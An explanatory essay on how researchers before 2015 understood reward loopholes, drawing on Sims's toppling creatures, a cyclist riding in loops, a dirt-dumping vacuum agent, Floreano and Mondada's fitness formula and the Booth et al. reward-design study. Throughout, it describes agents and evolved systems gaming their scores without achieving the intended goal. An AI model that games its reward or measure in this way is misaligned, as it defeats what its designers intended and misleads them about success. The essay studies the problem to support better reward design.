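# How machine learning and evolutionary computation practitioners explained reward loopholes before 2015

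## What a reward loophole is, and who met them before 2015

A reward loophole is a way to score highly on a stated measure without achieving what the measure's designer wanted. Loopholes appear when a person writes down a formula for success and uses an optimiser, a procedure that searches for whatever scores highest, to maximise it. Before 2015, researchers who evolved programs, robots and circuits on computers kept encountering loopholes, as did those who trained software agents by reward. These researchers had several names for the experience. The term "reward hacking", now common in AI safety, spread only later.

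### Where a person writes the score

Most of the stories about reward loopholes come from work with evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random ones. It scores every candidate, replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers, and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of researchers' anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, compares this to horse breeding, with an automatic criterion in place of the breeder's judgement. That criterion is the fitness function, the formula that scores candidates. For a legged robot, it might be the distance the robot walks before it falls. A person writes the fitness function, and the rest of the process is copying, chance and arithmetic, so the designer can express what they want only through that formula or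 the set-up of the trial.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the loop. The agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward signal. The learner uses that number to revise its estimate of how useful the old state was, and of the earlier choices that led there, and then picks again. What it is looking for is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the highest expected total of

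r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Here the person writes the reward function. A fitness function typically gives one verdict on a whole trial, whereas rewards arrive at every step and add up, so anything that an agent can collect again and again deserves suspicion.

These formulas can be very short. In *The Vacuum World*, a piece of university course code, a cleaning agent gets 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, loses one point for each step, and loses 1,000 if it does not return home. Textbooks call such an outside standard for an agent's success a performance measure. The formula counts the dirt inside the agent, the steps taken and the agent's final position, but not the dirt left on the floor.

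Agents learn slowly when reward arrives only at the end of a long task, so designers often added a shaping reward, which is extra reward for intermediate progress. Laud traces the idea to animal conditioning, where a trainer who wants an animal to press a lever first feeds it for coming near. A shaping reward becomes an error when it changes which behaviour is best. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes the result as a policy that is optimal with the extra rewards but suboptimal for the original task. For example, if reaching the goal gives a single reward of 10, circling past a milestone gives 1 every five steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, then circling forever is worth about 20 and the agent has no reason to finish. The simulated cyclist in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and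 Alstrøm, 1998) did something similar at one stage, riding in loops to collect its reward for progress. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping reward avoids this problem. It rewards only the discounted change in a fixed value attached to each state, so a lap back to the start earns nothing on balance.

### Sims's falling creatures

The best-known case comes from Karl Sims, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) presented block creatures that had evolved in a simulated physical world to swim, walk, jump, follow a target or compete for a green cube. Each creature's genes encoded its body, a set of jointed rigid blocks, and the network of simple computing elements that drove the joints. Sims specified neither the body nor the network, which evolved together.

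A typical run had 300 creatures. The program grew each one from its genes, simulated it for about ten seconds and scored its fitness. The best fifth survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places. Survivors with higher scores had more offspring. Some offspring were mutated copies of one parent, and others combined the genes of two. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took around three hours on a parallel machine with 32 processors.

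Sims scored movement on land by each creature's average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, he hoped for clever limbs or snakelike motion. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they gained speed by falling over when a trial began. Some added a somersault and got further.

Selection favoured height because a taller body travels farther when it falls. The simplest such body is a uniform rigid pole that tips about its foot. By the time it lies flat, its centre of mass has moved sideways by half its height. A pole twice as tall therefore covers twice the distance in the same ten seconds, scores twice as well and leaves twice as many offspring, without moving a joint. Walking needs limbs and some timing between them, which a random body with a random network is unlikely to have. A tall body can topple without either, because it starts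 upright and so already has the potential energy to fall.

Sims stopped tall creatures from scoring by falling over, without changing the velocity formula. Before scoring began, the program ran the simulation with no friction and no muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum, so a tall creature had already fallen. The walking runs then produced creatures that crawled, hopped or pulled themselves along like inchworms. For swimmers, Sims gave more weight to speed late in the trial, so that a single opening push would not win. In the contest for the cube, he made taller creatures start further back to keep them from falling onto it.

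Some of the creatures that Sims accepted did not walk either. One kind wagged an appendage in the air and rocked itself forward. Sims used "walking" loosely, for any form of land locomotion, so he counted rocking as a success and toppling as a failure. The velocity score did not separate the two. The difference depended on what Sims wanted, which was not reflected in the program until he added the settling period. Identifying any loophole requires knowing what somebody wanted, as well as the score and the behaviour.

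Sims gave the episode only two sentences in 1994, while explaining how to set up a land environment. The disappointed hopes and the somersaults come from the 2020 collection, which Sims co-authored, so the fuller account is first-hand but was written about 25 years later. Sims did describe the fix in 1994, and there would have been no need for it without the falling.

### What a loophole is not

An optimiser can also disappoint its user by getting stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that scores better than all its near variants but worse than a more distant one. To reach the better candidate, the search would have to pass through lower scores. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which this happened. Richard Lenski's team waited for digital organisms to evolve the ability to tell whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. About half of the populations evolved it, and in two cases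 the line of descent included mutations that had cut fitness by half.

When a search is merely stuck, the score is accurate. A poor walker gets a poor score, so the designer can see that it failed. Sims's towers, by contrast, scored well even though they never walked. But a search can be stuck and exploiting a loophole at the same time. A fast enough runner covers more ground in ten seconds than a falling tower does, so toppling may well have been a local optimum of Sims's measure as well as a loophole in it. People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the formula or the search was at fault.

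Modern readers are likely to misread the word "deceptive". In the genetic-algorithm literature from the late 1980s onwards, it described a fitness landscape (the map from candidates to scores), not an agent that misleads anyone. A landscape is deceptive when the partial evidence available to the search points away from the best candidate. Suppose strings of four binary digits are each scored by their number of zeros, except that 1111 scores five. Changing a one to a zero raises the score of almost any string. Averages over all sixteen strings also mislead, since those that begin with 0 average 2.5 and those that begin with 1 average 2.125. The search ends at 0000, which scores four, even though the formula correctly ranks 1111, the string the designer wants, first. A loophole is a fault in the formula instead, because the search finds a candidate that scores well but isn't what the designer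 wants.

Overfitting is a more closely related problem. A system overfits when it learns chance features of its training cases and then does badly on new ones. The usual test is to keep the scoring formula and change the cases. An overfitted solution then loses its high score, but a tower that scores by falling over would score just as well on any other flat ground.

Some cases could be classed as either reward loopholes or overfitting. In an experiment published in 2015, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn within their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated strictly, so a network could do well by doing the opposite of what its last reward suggested. Shuffling the order fixed the problem. Lehman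 and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function. By the fresh-cases test it is at least as much a case of overfitting, because the fitness formula never changed and the high scores depended on the order in which the objects happened to be presented.

The remaining case is the plain coding error, where a program does not compute what its programmer meant it to. Many coding errors just crash the run or lower every score, but some open a loophole. For example, a fault in the collision code let Sims's jumping creatures get into the air. Repairing such a fault brings the program back to its specification. The velocity score, however, correctly calculated the quantity Sims had chosen, so he had to change the specification of the trial.

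### What people called it

The page for Sims's 1994 video advertises a reel of "bloopers" in which the creatures had found "unexpected methods of cheating". The word "cheating" is a joke, since no rule in the simulated world forbade falling over. Lehman and colleagues still write of creatures that "cheat", of evolution finding a "loophole" and of evolution that can "outwit us". In one passage they reverse the roles and write that a revised fitness function "outwitted" evolution.

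"Bug" was the everyday alternative. It could mean a fault in the score, the simulated physics or the hardware, and it implied that the fault should be fixed. Lehman and colleagues describe the usual response as "Bugs are fixed, experiments are refocused". When the fault lay in the simulator, people spoke of evolution exploiting the simulator. Lehman and colleagues call that category "unintended debugging", which treats the exploits as useful. They use the heading "misspecified fitness functions" for cases where experimenters ask for something other than what they think they are asking for. That label dates from 2020, long after the events it covers, and it is more specific about the cause than most of what people said at the time.

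Reinforcement learning researchers used drier terms. Wiewiora writes of shaping rewards that risk "distracting" the learner from its goals. Laud uses "shaping error" for guidance so inaccurate that it no longer speeds up learning as it should, which is a narrower problem than that of the circling cyclist.

The last group of phrases resembles proverbs. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned people who set performance measures that "you often get what you ask for". Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, put this more strongly as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and compared it to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas. Biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory have their own version. According to Lehman and colleagues, the first rule of directed evolution is "you get what you select for".

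The choice of phrase mattered because each one suggests a different source of the problem. People who say "bug" will check the source code, while those who say "misspecified" will re-examine the formula and whoever wrote it. "Cheating" and "outwitting" imply a cleverness that the search does not literally have, and they encourage people to admire the result more than to fix the problem. Of these phrases, only the proverbs are about measures in general.

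### The communities

Genetic algorithms are the oldest of the evolutionary lines. John Holland's founding book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, appeared in 1975, the field had its own international conference by 1985, and David Goldberg's textbook followed in 1989. Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, whereas earlier work had mostly evolved strings of digits, took shape around 1990, and John Koza published its standard reference in 1992. People in both fields mostly wanted solutions to engineering problems, so they noticed when a solution scored well on their formula without meeting the target it was supposed to measure.

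Evolutionary robotics developed in the 1990s. Its practitioners evolved robot controllers, often in simulation first because physical trials are slow. A controller that did well in the simulator could do badly on the real robot. They called this loss of performance the reality gap, and it gave them reason to suspect the simulator whenever a score looked too good.

Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and machines, took its name in the late 1980s and had different aims. Much of its work had no explicit fitness function. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built in 1990, self-copying programs competed for processor time and memory, and those that copied themselves successfully persisted. Parasites soon evolved that ran their neighbours' copying code, which let them survive with shorter genomes. This could hardly be a loophole by the definition above, since Ray had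 stated no measure for the parasites to score on. He had hoped for an interesting and alien tree of life, and was delighted. Researchers used to such systems would naturally react to an evolved trick differently from engineers working to a deadline.

Sims worked partly in this field and partly in computer graphics, and his creatures became famous in both. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures*, Taylor and Massey (2001) describe a spate of attempts, including their own, to rebuild his system on ordinary PCs. They also warn of deficiencies in the off-the-shelf physics engines these attempts relied on.

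Reinforcement learning took its ideas from the psychology of conditioning and developed alongside these fields with limited contact. By 1992 Gerald Tesauro had a program that learned backgammon this way. Laud's list of early shaping work begins with Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti's small mobile robot in 1993 and includes Maja Matarić's foraging robots in 1994 and Randløv's simulated bicycle in 1998. Sutton and Barto (2018) used the bicycle's paths for the cover design of the second edition of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook.

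People in these communities explained loopholes in five ways that are hard to reconcile. Some thought the designer had written the wrong score and should write a better one. Others thought the score was right but incomplete, because it lacked a constraint so obvious to experts that nobody had thought to include it. When the task used simulated physics, some blamed the simulator. Others saw the surprising solution as creative and thought it might be worth more than the one they had asked for. A few, including Russell, saw a general problem that any sufficiently strong optimiser would raise. All five views existed before 2015, and anyone with some experience in the field knew of the events behind them. Yet researchers debugged their loopholes or enjoyed them, which leaves the question of why they did not build a field of safety research around them.

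## What the textbooks advised about measures and rewards

By the end of the 1990s, the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and on reinforcement learning both warned readers about reward loopholes. They gave much the same advice, that designers should score the result they want and let the agent work out how to achieve it. Russell and Norvig used a vacuum cleaner as an example, and Sutton and Barto used a chess program. The advice was good but hard to follow, because people who trained robots often found that a score for the final result alone gave the search no guidance. They added scores for intermediate steps, which created new loopholes.

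### The vacuum cleaner

In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an ideal rational agent as one that takes the action with the best expected score on its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows. They want outside observers to set the measure, because some agents would delude themselves about how well they had done. For an agent that vacuums a dirty floor, they suggest that a plausible measure is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, and that a more sophisticated one would also count electricity and noise. They add that measuring only the first hour would favour agents that start fast and then do little.

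The textbook warns in a footnote that if the score counts dirt cleaned up, a clever agent will carry in fresh dirt every morning and score well by removing it. What you really want to know is how clean the floor is, but the footnote adds that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. A sensible person might therefore write a bad measure, because judging a floor means inspecting all of it.

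By the third edition, of 2010, the example had moved into the main text of *Intelligent Agents*, and the agent no longer needed to fetch dirt from outside. It cleans the floor, dumps the dirt back onto it and cleans it again. In 1995 the agent was "clever", which made the trick sound unusually ingenious. Now it is "rational", and the trick follows from the definition, since an agent that could raise its score by dumping dirt and didn't do so would not be rational.

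As an invented example of how much depends on the measure, suppose the floor has 30 squares with one unit of dirt on each. The agent cleans one square a minute and can empty its bag over the whole floor in one minute. A shift lasts 480 minutes. An agent that never dumps dirt cleans the floor in 30 minutes, stops and scores 30. An agent that dumps cleans for 30 minutes, dumps for one and starts again. It collects 450 units in 15 of these 31-minute rounds and another 15 in the remaining 15 minutes, for a score of 465, the highest any schedule can reach.

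The third edition proposes a different measure, one point for each clean square at each time step. If we count the clean squares at the end of every minute, the honest agent gets 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 points in the first half-hour and 30 points a minute for the other 450 minutes, for a total of 13,965. The dumping agent gets the same 465 points in each of its 15 rounds, nothing for the minutes in which it dumps, and 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 points at the end. Its total is 7,095, so dumping now roughly halves its score.

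The chapter draws a general rule from the example, which is that designers should base the measure on what they want in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave. Here, that means scoring the agent on whether the floor is clean rather than on the act of cleaning. For a similar reason, the third edition rules out scores based on the agent's own opinion, since an agent could achieve a perfect score by deluding itself.

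The chapter says that the rule does not settle everything. A floor that is half clean all day has the same average cleanliness as one that is spotless for half the day and filthy for the rest, so the formula scores them equally. The formula also doesn't account for where the dirt goes, so an agent that swept everything into the next room would score as well as one that kept it in the bag. Designers who follow the rule still have to think of everything they want in the environment, including things they have never had to state.

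How much harm a bad measure does also depends on what the agent can do. In the third edition's worked example, the world has two squares and the agent can only move left, move right and suck up dirt. It cannot dump anything, so counting the dirt it collects would do little harm, but the same measure fails once the agent can empty its bag. Students who practised in such small worlds could read the warning without ever seeing the problem.

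### What, not how

Sutton and Barto gave their version of the rule in the first edition of *Reinforcement Learning* (1998). The drafts of 2014 and 2015 and the second edition of 2018 repeat it almost word for word. The reward, they write, is a way of communicating to the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should get a reward only for winning, not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Otherwise it might find a way to take its opponent's pieces even at the cost of losing the game.

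A designer can easily write a reward with this fault. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the designer adds 0.1 for each pawn's worth of captured material, counting a knight as 3 pawns, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A program that takes one knight and wins scores 1.3, while one that takes 30 pawns' worth and loses scores 2. If the bonus were 0.01 a pawn, captures could never outweigh the difference between a loss and a win, though the program might still accept a slightly lower chance of winning to make more of them. Shrinking the bonus helps in chess because a game has only so many pieces to take. It is less safe where the agent can keep collecting the bonus, as the cyclist that rode in loops did.

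A designer who knows that captures usually help can still use that knowledge. Sutton and Barto recommend putting it in the initial policy or the initial value function, which is the learner's starting estimate of how much reward will follow from each state. The program could start with the estimate that being a queen ahead is good, and it would revise that estimate if it then lost games in which it was a queen ahead. Those losses would not change a reward for captures, because the program adjusts its estimates to fit the reward it is given.

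In the second edition of their textbook, Sutton and Barto added a section on designing reward signals, which describes the practical difficulties more fully. Rewards often arrive too rarely for the agent to learn from them, and designers mostly search for a workable reward by informal trial and error. Extra rewards for subgoals can lead the agent to fail at the overall goal. Sutton and Barto also warn that agents can find unexpected ways to obtain reward, some of them dangerous.

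A reward for a result can also leave out part of what the designer wanted. In one of the book's exercises, a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and shows no improvement. Any escape earns a total of 1, whether it takes 20 steps or 10,000. The designer presumably wanted the robot to escape quickly but rewarded it only for escaping. The usual remedy is to give a reward of −1 for every step until the robot is out.

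The rule of rewarding what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it, also doesn't prevent every loophole. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a reward that researchers have used to teach robots to walk, which is proportional to forward motion. Sims scored his creatures on almost the same thing, their average ground velocity. His measure followed the rule by describing a result and leaving the method open, and the creatures evolved to fall over. The rule helps designers avoid rewarding behaviour that doesn't produce the result they want, but it can still lead to that result by a method they would have rejected.

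### When the right reward never comes

The main practical objection to the advice was that scoring only the final result often gives every candidate zero. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, surveyed the scores that researchers had used to evolve controllers, mainly for real robots. In one of their examples, a robot has to find objects, pick them up and carry them to a nest. A score based only on the final result counts the objects in the nest at the end of the trial. A random controller will almost never deliver one, so the whole starting population scores zero. Selection then can't favor any controller over another, and evolution cannot start. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem.

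The odds of succeeding by chance fall quickly as a task requires more correct choices. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a random controller succeeds about once in a million attempts. A population of 100 running for 100 generations would make 10,000 attempts, with about a 1% chance of producing a success by luck. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. A table-tennis robot that gets a reward only for winning a match may never win one, and so may never receive a reward.

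Nelson and colleagues sorted fitness functions by how much the designer had to know about the solution in advance. Behavioural functions measure how the robot acts and require a lot of this knowledge, while aggregate functions measure only what the robot has achieved and require very little. Tailored functions combine the two. If a robot has to reach a light, for example, a reward for arriving is aggregate, and a reward for time spent facing the light is behavioural. Even a reward for getting close to the light assumes something about the solution, because walls may force the robot to move away from the light first.

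Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common, and designers arrived at them by trial and error. Nelson and colleagues favoured a move towards aggregate functions, which amounts to the textbooks' advice, but for a different reason. Sutton and Barto worried that an agent would collect rewards for intermediate steps without reaching the goal, while Nelson and colleagues worried that the robot would do exactly what the designer had pictured, so evolution would produce nothing new. They point out that robots rewarded for turning when their front sensors detect something learn to do only that, and not to avoid obstacles as such.

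The survey mentions loopholes only in passing. In 2004, Macinnes and Di Paolo evolved the bodies and controllers of robots built from Lego and servo motors, and scored each robot by how far it moved. They let it settle before measuring, so that it could not score by falling. Sims had taken the same precaution ten years earlier. Nelson and colleagues note that the settling period makes the score "technically tailored, to a small degree", because it adds a little of the designer's knowledge to an otherwise pure measure.

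One way to get evolution started without rewarding intermediate steps was to begin with an easier task and gradually make it harder. One team evolved a simulated robot to carry a peg out of an arena, scoring it throughout only by how quickly it finished. For the first 100 generations, the robot started with the peg already in its gripper. For the next 400, it started with the peg directly in front of it, and for the last 100, it started from a random position. To choose these stages, the designers still needed to know roughly what a solution looked like.

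Another method was to use a cruder score temporarily. In 2006 Nelson and Edward Grant evolved controllers for teams of robots that competed to find each other's goal in a maze. The normal score counted wins, draws and losses. When no controller could win a game, the program scored them by how far their robots had travelled, with deductions for getting stuck or overdriving the motors. A robot could presumably have earned points for distance without searching for anything, but that would have helped only until some controller won.

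The survey found that by 2008 researchers had successfully used aggregate or nearly aggregate scores for each of the field's common tasks, such as walking and avoiding obstacles. These tasks were simple enough that a random population would contain some individuals that did slightly better than others. Nobody had shown that the approach would work for complex behaviour.

### Three factors against three loopholes

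A well-known behavioural score comes from Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*. They evolved a neural network to drive a Khepera robot around a looped corridor without hitting the walls, and ran the evolution entirely on the real robot. The Khepera was a disc 55 mm across, with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that react to nearby objects. The corridor was only 8 to 12 cm wide, so some sensors were slightly active most of the time.

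Floreano and Mondada wanted the robot to explore as much as it could while avoiding obstacles. They also wanted it to be able to assess its own performance in any environment, without an external observer, so they built the score from quantities measured on the robot itself:

Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

The variables V, Δv and i all range from 0 to 1. V is the average speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. Δv is the difference between the wheels' speeds, taking direction into account, and i is the reading of the most active infrared sensor, which rises as the robot approaches a wall.

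Each factor closes a loophole that the other two leave open:

- Without V, the robot could park in the middle of the corridor. Its wheels would have no difference in speed, and it would never hit anything.
- Without the factor containing Δv, it could spin on the spot, with its wheels turning at full speed in opposite directions.
- Without the factor containing i, it could drive straight into a wall and keep its wheels turning.

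Parking and spinning earn nothing because the formula multiplies the factors. Suppose the sensors read 0.2 in the middle of the corridor. A parked robot then scores 0 × 1 × 0.8 = 0, and a robot spinning at full speed scores 1 × 0 × 0.8 = 0. A robot moving at a speed of 0.8, with a wheel difference of 0.04 and a sensor reading of 0.3, scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.45. If Floreano and Mondada had averaged the factors instead, the parked and spinning robots would each have scored 0.6, against 0.77 for the robot driving properly.

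Yet the formula doesn't require the robot to get anywhere. It rewards driving backwards as much as driving forwards, so a robot that shuttled up and down one straight stretch could score nearly as well as one that completed laps. In a large empty room, driving in wide circles would also score well. But Nelson and colleagues report that after 50 generations the fittest network could travel around the corridor indefinitely without hitting walls or getting stuck in corners. The corridor's shape probably helped, since a robot that keeps moving forward in a narrow loop can hardly avoid going round it.

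This was a poor measure by Russell and Norvig's rule, because every term describes the robot's own wheels or sensors rather than what it has explored. But a random network that moves even a little scores slightly more than one that stands still, so selection could begin in the first generation. Floreano and Mondada had chosen a measure on which evolution could make gradual progress over one that followed the rule more closely, and had thought carefully about how a robot might exploit it.

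In a 1996 follow-up, *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada removed some of that guidance by dropping the factor for driving straight. They also gave the robot a simulated battery that ran down over time, and marked the charger with a light. The score still rewarded only speed and distance from walls, but the robots evolved to return to the charger periodically, because a robot with a flat battery could not add to its score. Floreano and Mondada attribute this to removing constraints in the earlier design. The result supports the textbooks' advice, since a useful behaviour appeared that the score did not specify.

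### Ball-in-a-cup

By 2013, roboticists who used reinforcement learning called the difficulty of writing a good reward the "curse of goal specification", by analogy with the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the number of possible states as a robot gains more joints. Stating a goal takes much less work than programming the behaviour, but it was still surprisingly hard to do well. For example, if a robot that is meant to bounce a ball on a racket is rewarded for how close the ball comes to a chosen height, it may rest the ball on the racket and lift it instead.

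Jens Kober and Jan Peters encountered a reward loophole when they taught a robot arm to play ball-in-a-cup, a children's game in which the player swings a ball on a string into the air and catches it in a cup. The natural reward is 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, but a learner that never catches the ball learns nothing from that. They therefore first based the reward on how close the ball came to the cup during the swing. The algorithm scored well by hitting the cup with the ball from below or from the side, which is easier than a catch and brings the ball just as close.

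Their next reward ignored everything except the moment when the ball passes the height of the rim on its way down. At that moment the robot gets

r = exp(−100 d²)

where d is the horizontal distance between the ball and the cup. If d is in metres, a perfect drop earns 1, a miss by 5 cm earns 0.78 and a miss by 20 cm earns about 0.02. A ball that strikes the cup from below never comes down past the rim, so it earns nothing.

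This closed the loophole but brought back the bootstrap problem, because any swing that left the ball below the rim also earned zero. Kober and Peters therefore started from a demonstration. A person moved the robot's arm through the throw by hand while the robot recorded the motion. When the robot repeated it, the ball rose above the rim but missed the cup by several centimetres. After about 75 rounds of learning, the ball regularly went in.

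The solution is close to what Sutton and Barto had recommended. The demonstration put knowledge of how to throw into the initial policy, where practice could improve on it, and the reward depended on where the ball came down. The reward was not quite a pure statement of the goal, though, because Kober and Peters had to add the fact that a ball can enter a cup only from above. They presumably saw no need to include this until the robot hit the cup from below.

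### How practitioners design rewards

In 2023 Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, examined whether reinforcement learning practitioners follow the rule. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues also point out that Sutton and Barto break the rule themselves by giving one of their book's agents, Dyna-Q+, a bonus on top of its reward to encourage exploration.

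In the main study, 30 people each spent an hour on a small task. Booth and colleagues defined an expert as anyone who had done research on or with reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Most participants were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. They had to train an agent on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

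Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Under the rule, the obvious choice was to give 1 whenever the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every algorithm on offer could learn from that reward, but 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties for something other than hunger.

For 53% of the participants, the final reward function did not encode the task. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each participant's rewards and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy for the true goal did. 83% of the reward functions passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. A participant could thus have tested a faulty reward function on an easy layout, seen it work and submitted it.

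One participant considered being neither hungry nor thirsty best and gave it 1, and considered being both worst and gave it −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Each number seems reasonable alone, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way there. Walking there earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The agent then eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, which earns 10, and walks back hungry and thirsty, which loses 9. The trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, while standing at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4.

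This participant was typical. While they worked, 83% of the experts talked about rewards as grades for how good each state was, and only 30% considered how the rewards would add up over time. Reinforcement learning agents maximise the total reward, so staying in a mildly good state may earn more than reaching an excellent one that takes effort. Treating rewards as grades is the same error that sent the simulated cyclist round in loops 25 years earlier, although these participants had a much simpler problem and decades of published advice to draw on.

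Trial and error also led participants to tune their rewards to their own set-ups. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 reward functions for this task and found that how well a function worked with one discount factor barely predicted how well it worked with another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 scored 0.07. Of the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and whose rewards at least suited the easy layouts, 15 submitted a reward that did much worse, with at least one standard algorithm, than another they had abandoned.

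The study covers one toy task, and its $10 bonus may explain why nearly everyone departed from the plain reward. The bonus went to participants whose agents ranked in the top ten for performance accumulated over training, so a reward that sped up learning could help them win it even if the plain reward would have worked eventually. But the bonus cannot explain why half of them ended up rewarding the wrong behaviour, since an agent that never leaves the water scores badly on the measure used to award it.

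Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners write two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then adjust the training reward freely and still judge the trained agent by the reward that defines the task. An agent that drank all day would score close to zero on time spent fed, and the designer would notice. This only works if somebody can state the true measure correctly. That was easy on a grid with one piece of food, but Booth and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard in many real tasks.

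## The view that a loophole is the designer's error

Under the standard theory of reinforcement learning, a reward loophole means that the designer wrote the wrong reward. The reward defines the task, so a learner that collects as much reward as possible has succeeded, even if the result disappoints the designer. On this view, the simulated cyclist that rode in loops had learned its task well, but Randløv and Alstrøm had set a different task from the one they intended.

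Sutton and Barto come close to saying that a loophole is the designer's error. They write that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward", so people who want something from it must choose rewards that lead it to achieve their goals. This correctly describes what the algorithms are for, although "always" is literally false because learners often get stuck. An agent that maximizes a badly chosen reward is working correctly, just as a calculator is when it adds up numbers that its user mistyped.

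If the reward defines the task, it is hard to avoid concluding that a loophole is the designer's error. The doubts are about whether designers can write down what they want, whether a single number could express it, and whether the reward in a working system only states the goal.

### One person writes the goal, another builds the learner

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) defends separating the reward from the learner. A well-posed problem needs only a function that assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, and the theory does not cover where that function came from. Barto admits that this leaves out much of what psychologists call motivation, and all of utility theory, which studies how numbers can represent preferences. But he calls it "a distinct advantage" because researchers could improve their learning algorithms without assuming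 anything about how a particular application generates its rewards.

Backgammon is a good example of how well this can work. Tesauro's program, TD-Gammon, was rewarded only when it won. The first version had almost no built-in knowledge of the game, but Sutton and Barto report that after about 300,000 games against itself it played roughly as well as the best earlier programs. Later versions played certain opening positions differently from the best human players, who analysed these moves and adopted them. Nobody had reason to suspect a loophole, because the rules of backgammon define winning exactly and the reward measured nothing else. If the program had been rewarded for hitting the opponent's pieces, the same unusual moves would have been much harder to interpret.

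The separation also helps people find faults. When an agent behaves badly, they can work out which behaviour would score highest under its reward. If the bad behaviour scores highest, the reward is wrong; otherwise, the learner is at fault. Booth and colleagues could run this check because their task was a small grid. Nobody could have run it for Sims's creatures, because nobody knew how fast a creature made of his blocks could go.

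Agreeing on who made the error does not always solve the problem. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, which served as the fitness function, and Punch's team supplied the evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, and the team asked why the model had not covered that case. If the author of a measure is responsible for it, the error was the physicists'. But after the physicists corrected the model, the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

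### The reward hypothesis

Blaming the designer for every loophole assumes that some reward would have expressed the goal correctly. Sutton published this assumption on his website in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, and he and Barto credit Michael Littman with suggesting it. It covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", and holds that we can properly think of every one of them as maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a single number, the reward, which the agent receives at each step. In symbols, the agent at time t maximises

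E[G(t)], where G(t) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T)

Here R(t+1) is the reward at the next step, T is the last step, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. If a task has no last step, the total could be infinite, so Sutton and Barto usually add the discount factor γ.

Because the reward is a single number, the designer has to decide how much each goal counts against the others. Sutton and Barto suggest that a robot arm could get 1 for each object it moves and a small penalty for jerky motion. Suppose a fast style moves 12 objects a minute with 50 units of jerkiness, and a gentle one moves 9 with 10 units. With a penalty of 0.05 a unit, the fast style earns more reward, 9.5 to 8.5, but with a penalty of 0.1, the gentle style earns more, 8 to 7. According to the hypothesis, some reward captures what the designer wants, but the designer still has to find it.

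If the hypothesis is true, the designer of every reward with a loophole could in principle have written a better one. If it is false, some goals have no correct reward, and it makes little sense to blame designers for failing to write one.

### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto treat the calculation of the reward as part of the environment, even when it happens inside a robot. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors, joints, sensors and battery are therefore part of the environment, and the agent is only the part that makes choices. Barto applies the same division to animals, placing the source of the reward signal inside the nervous system but outside the component that learns.

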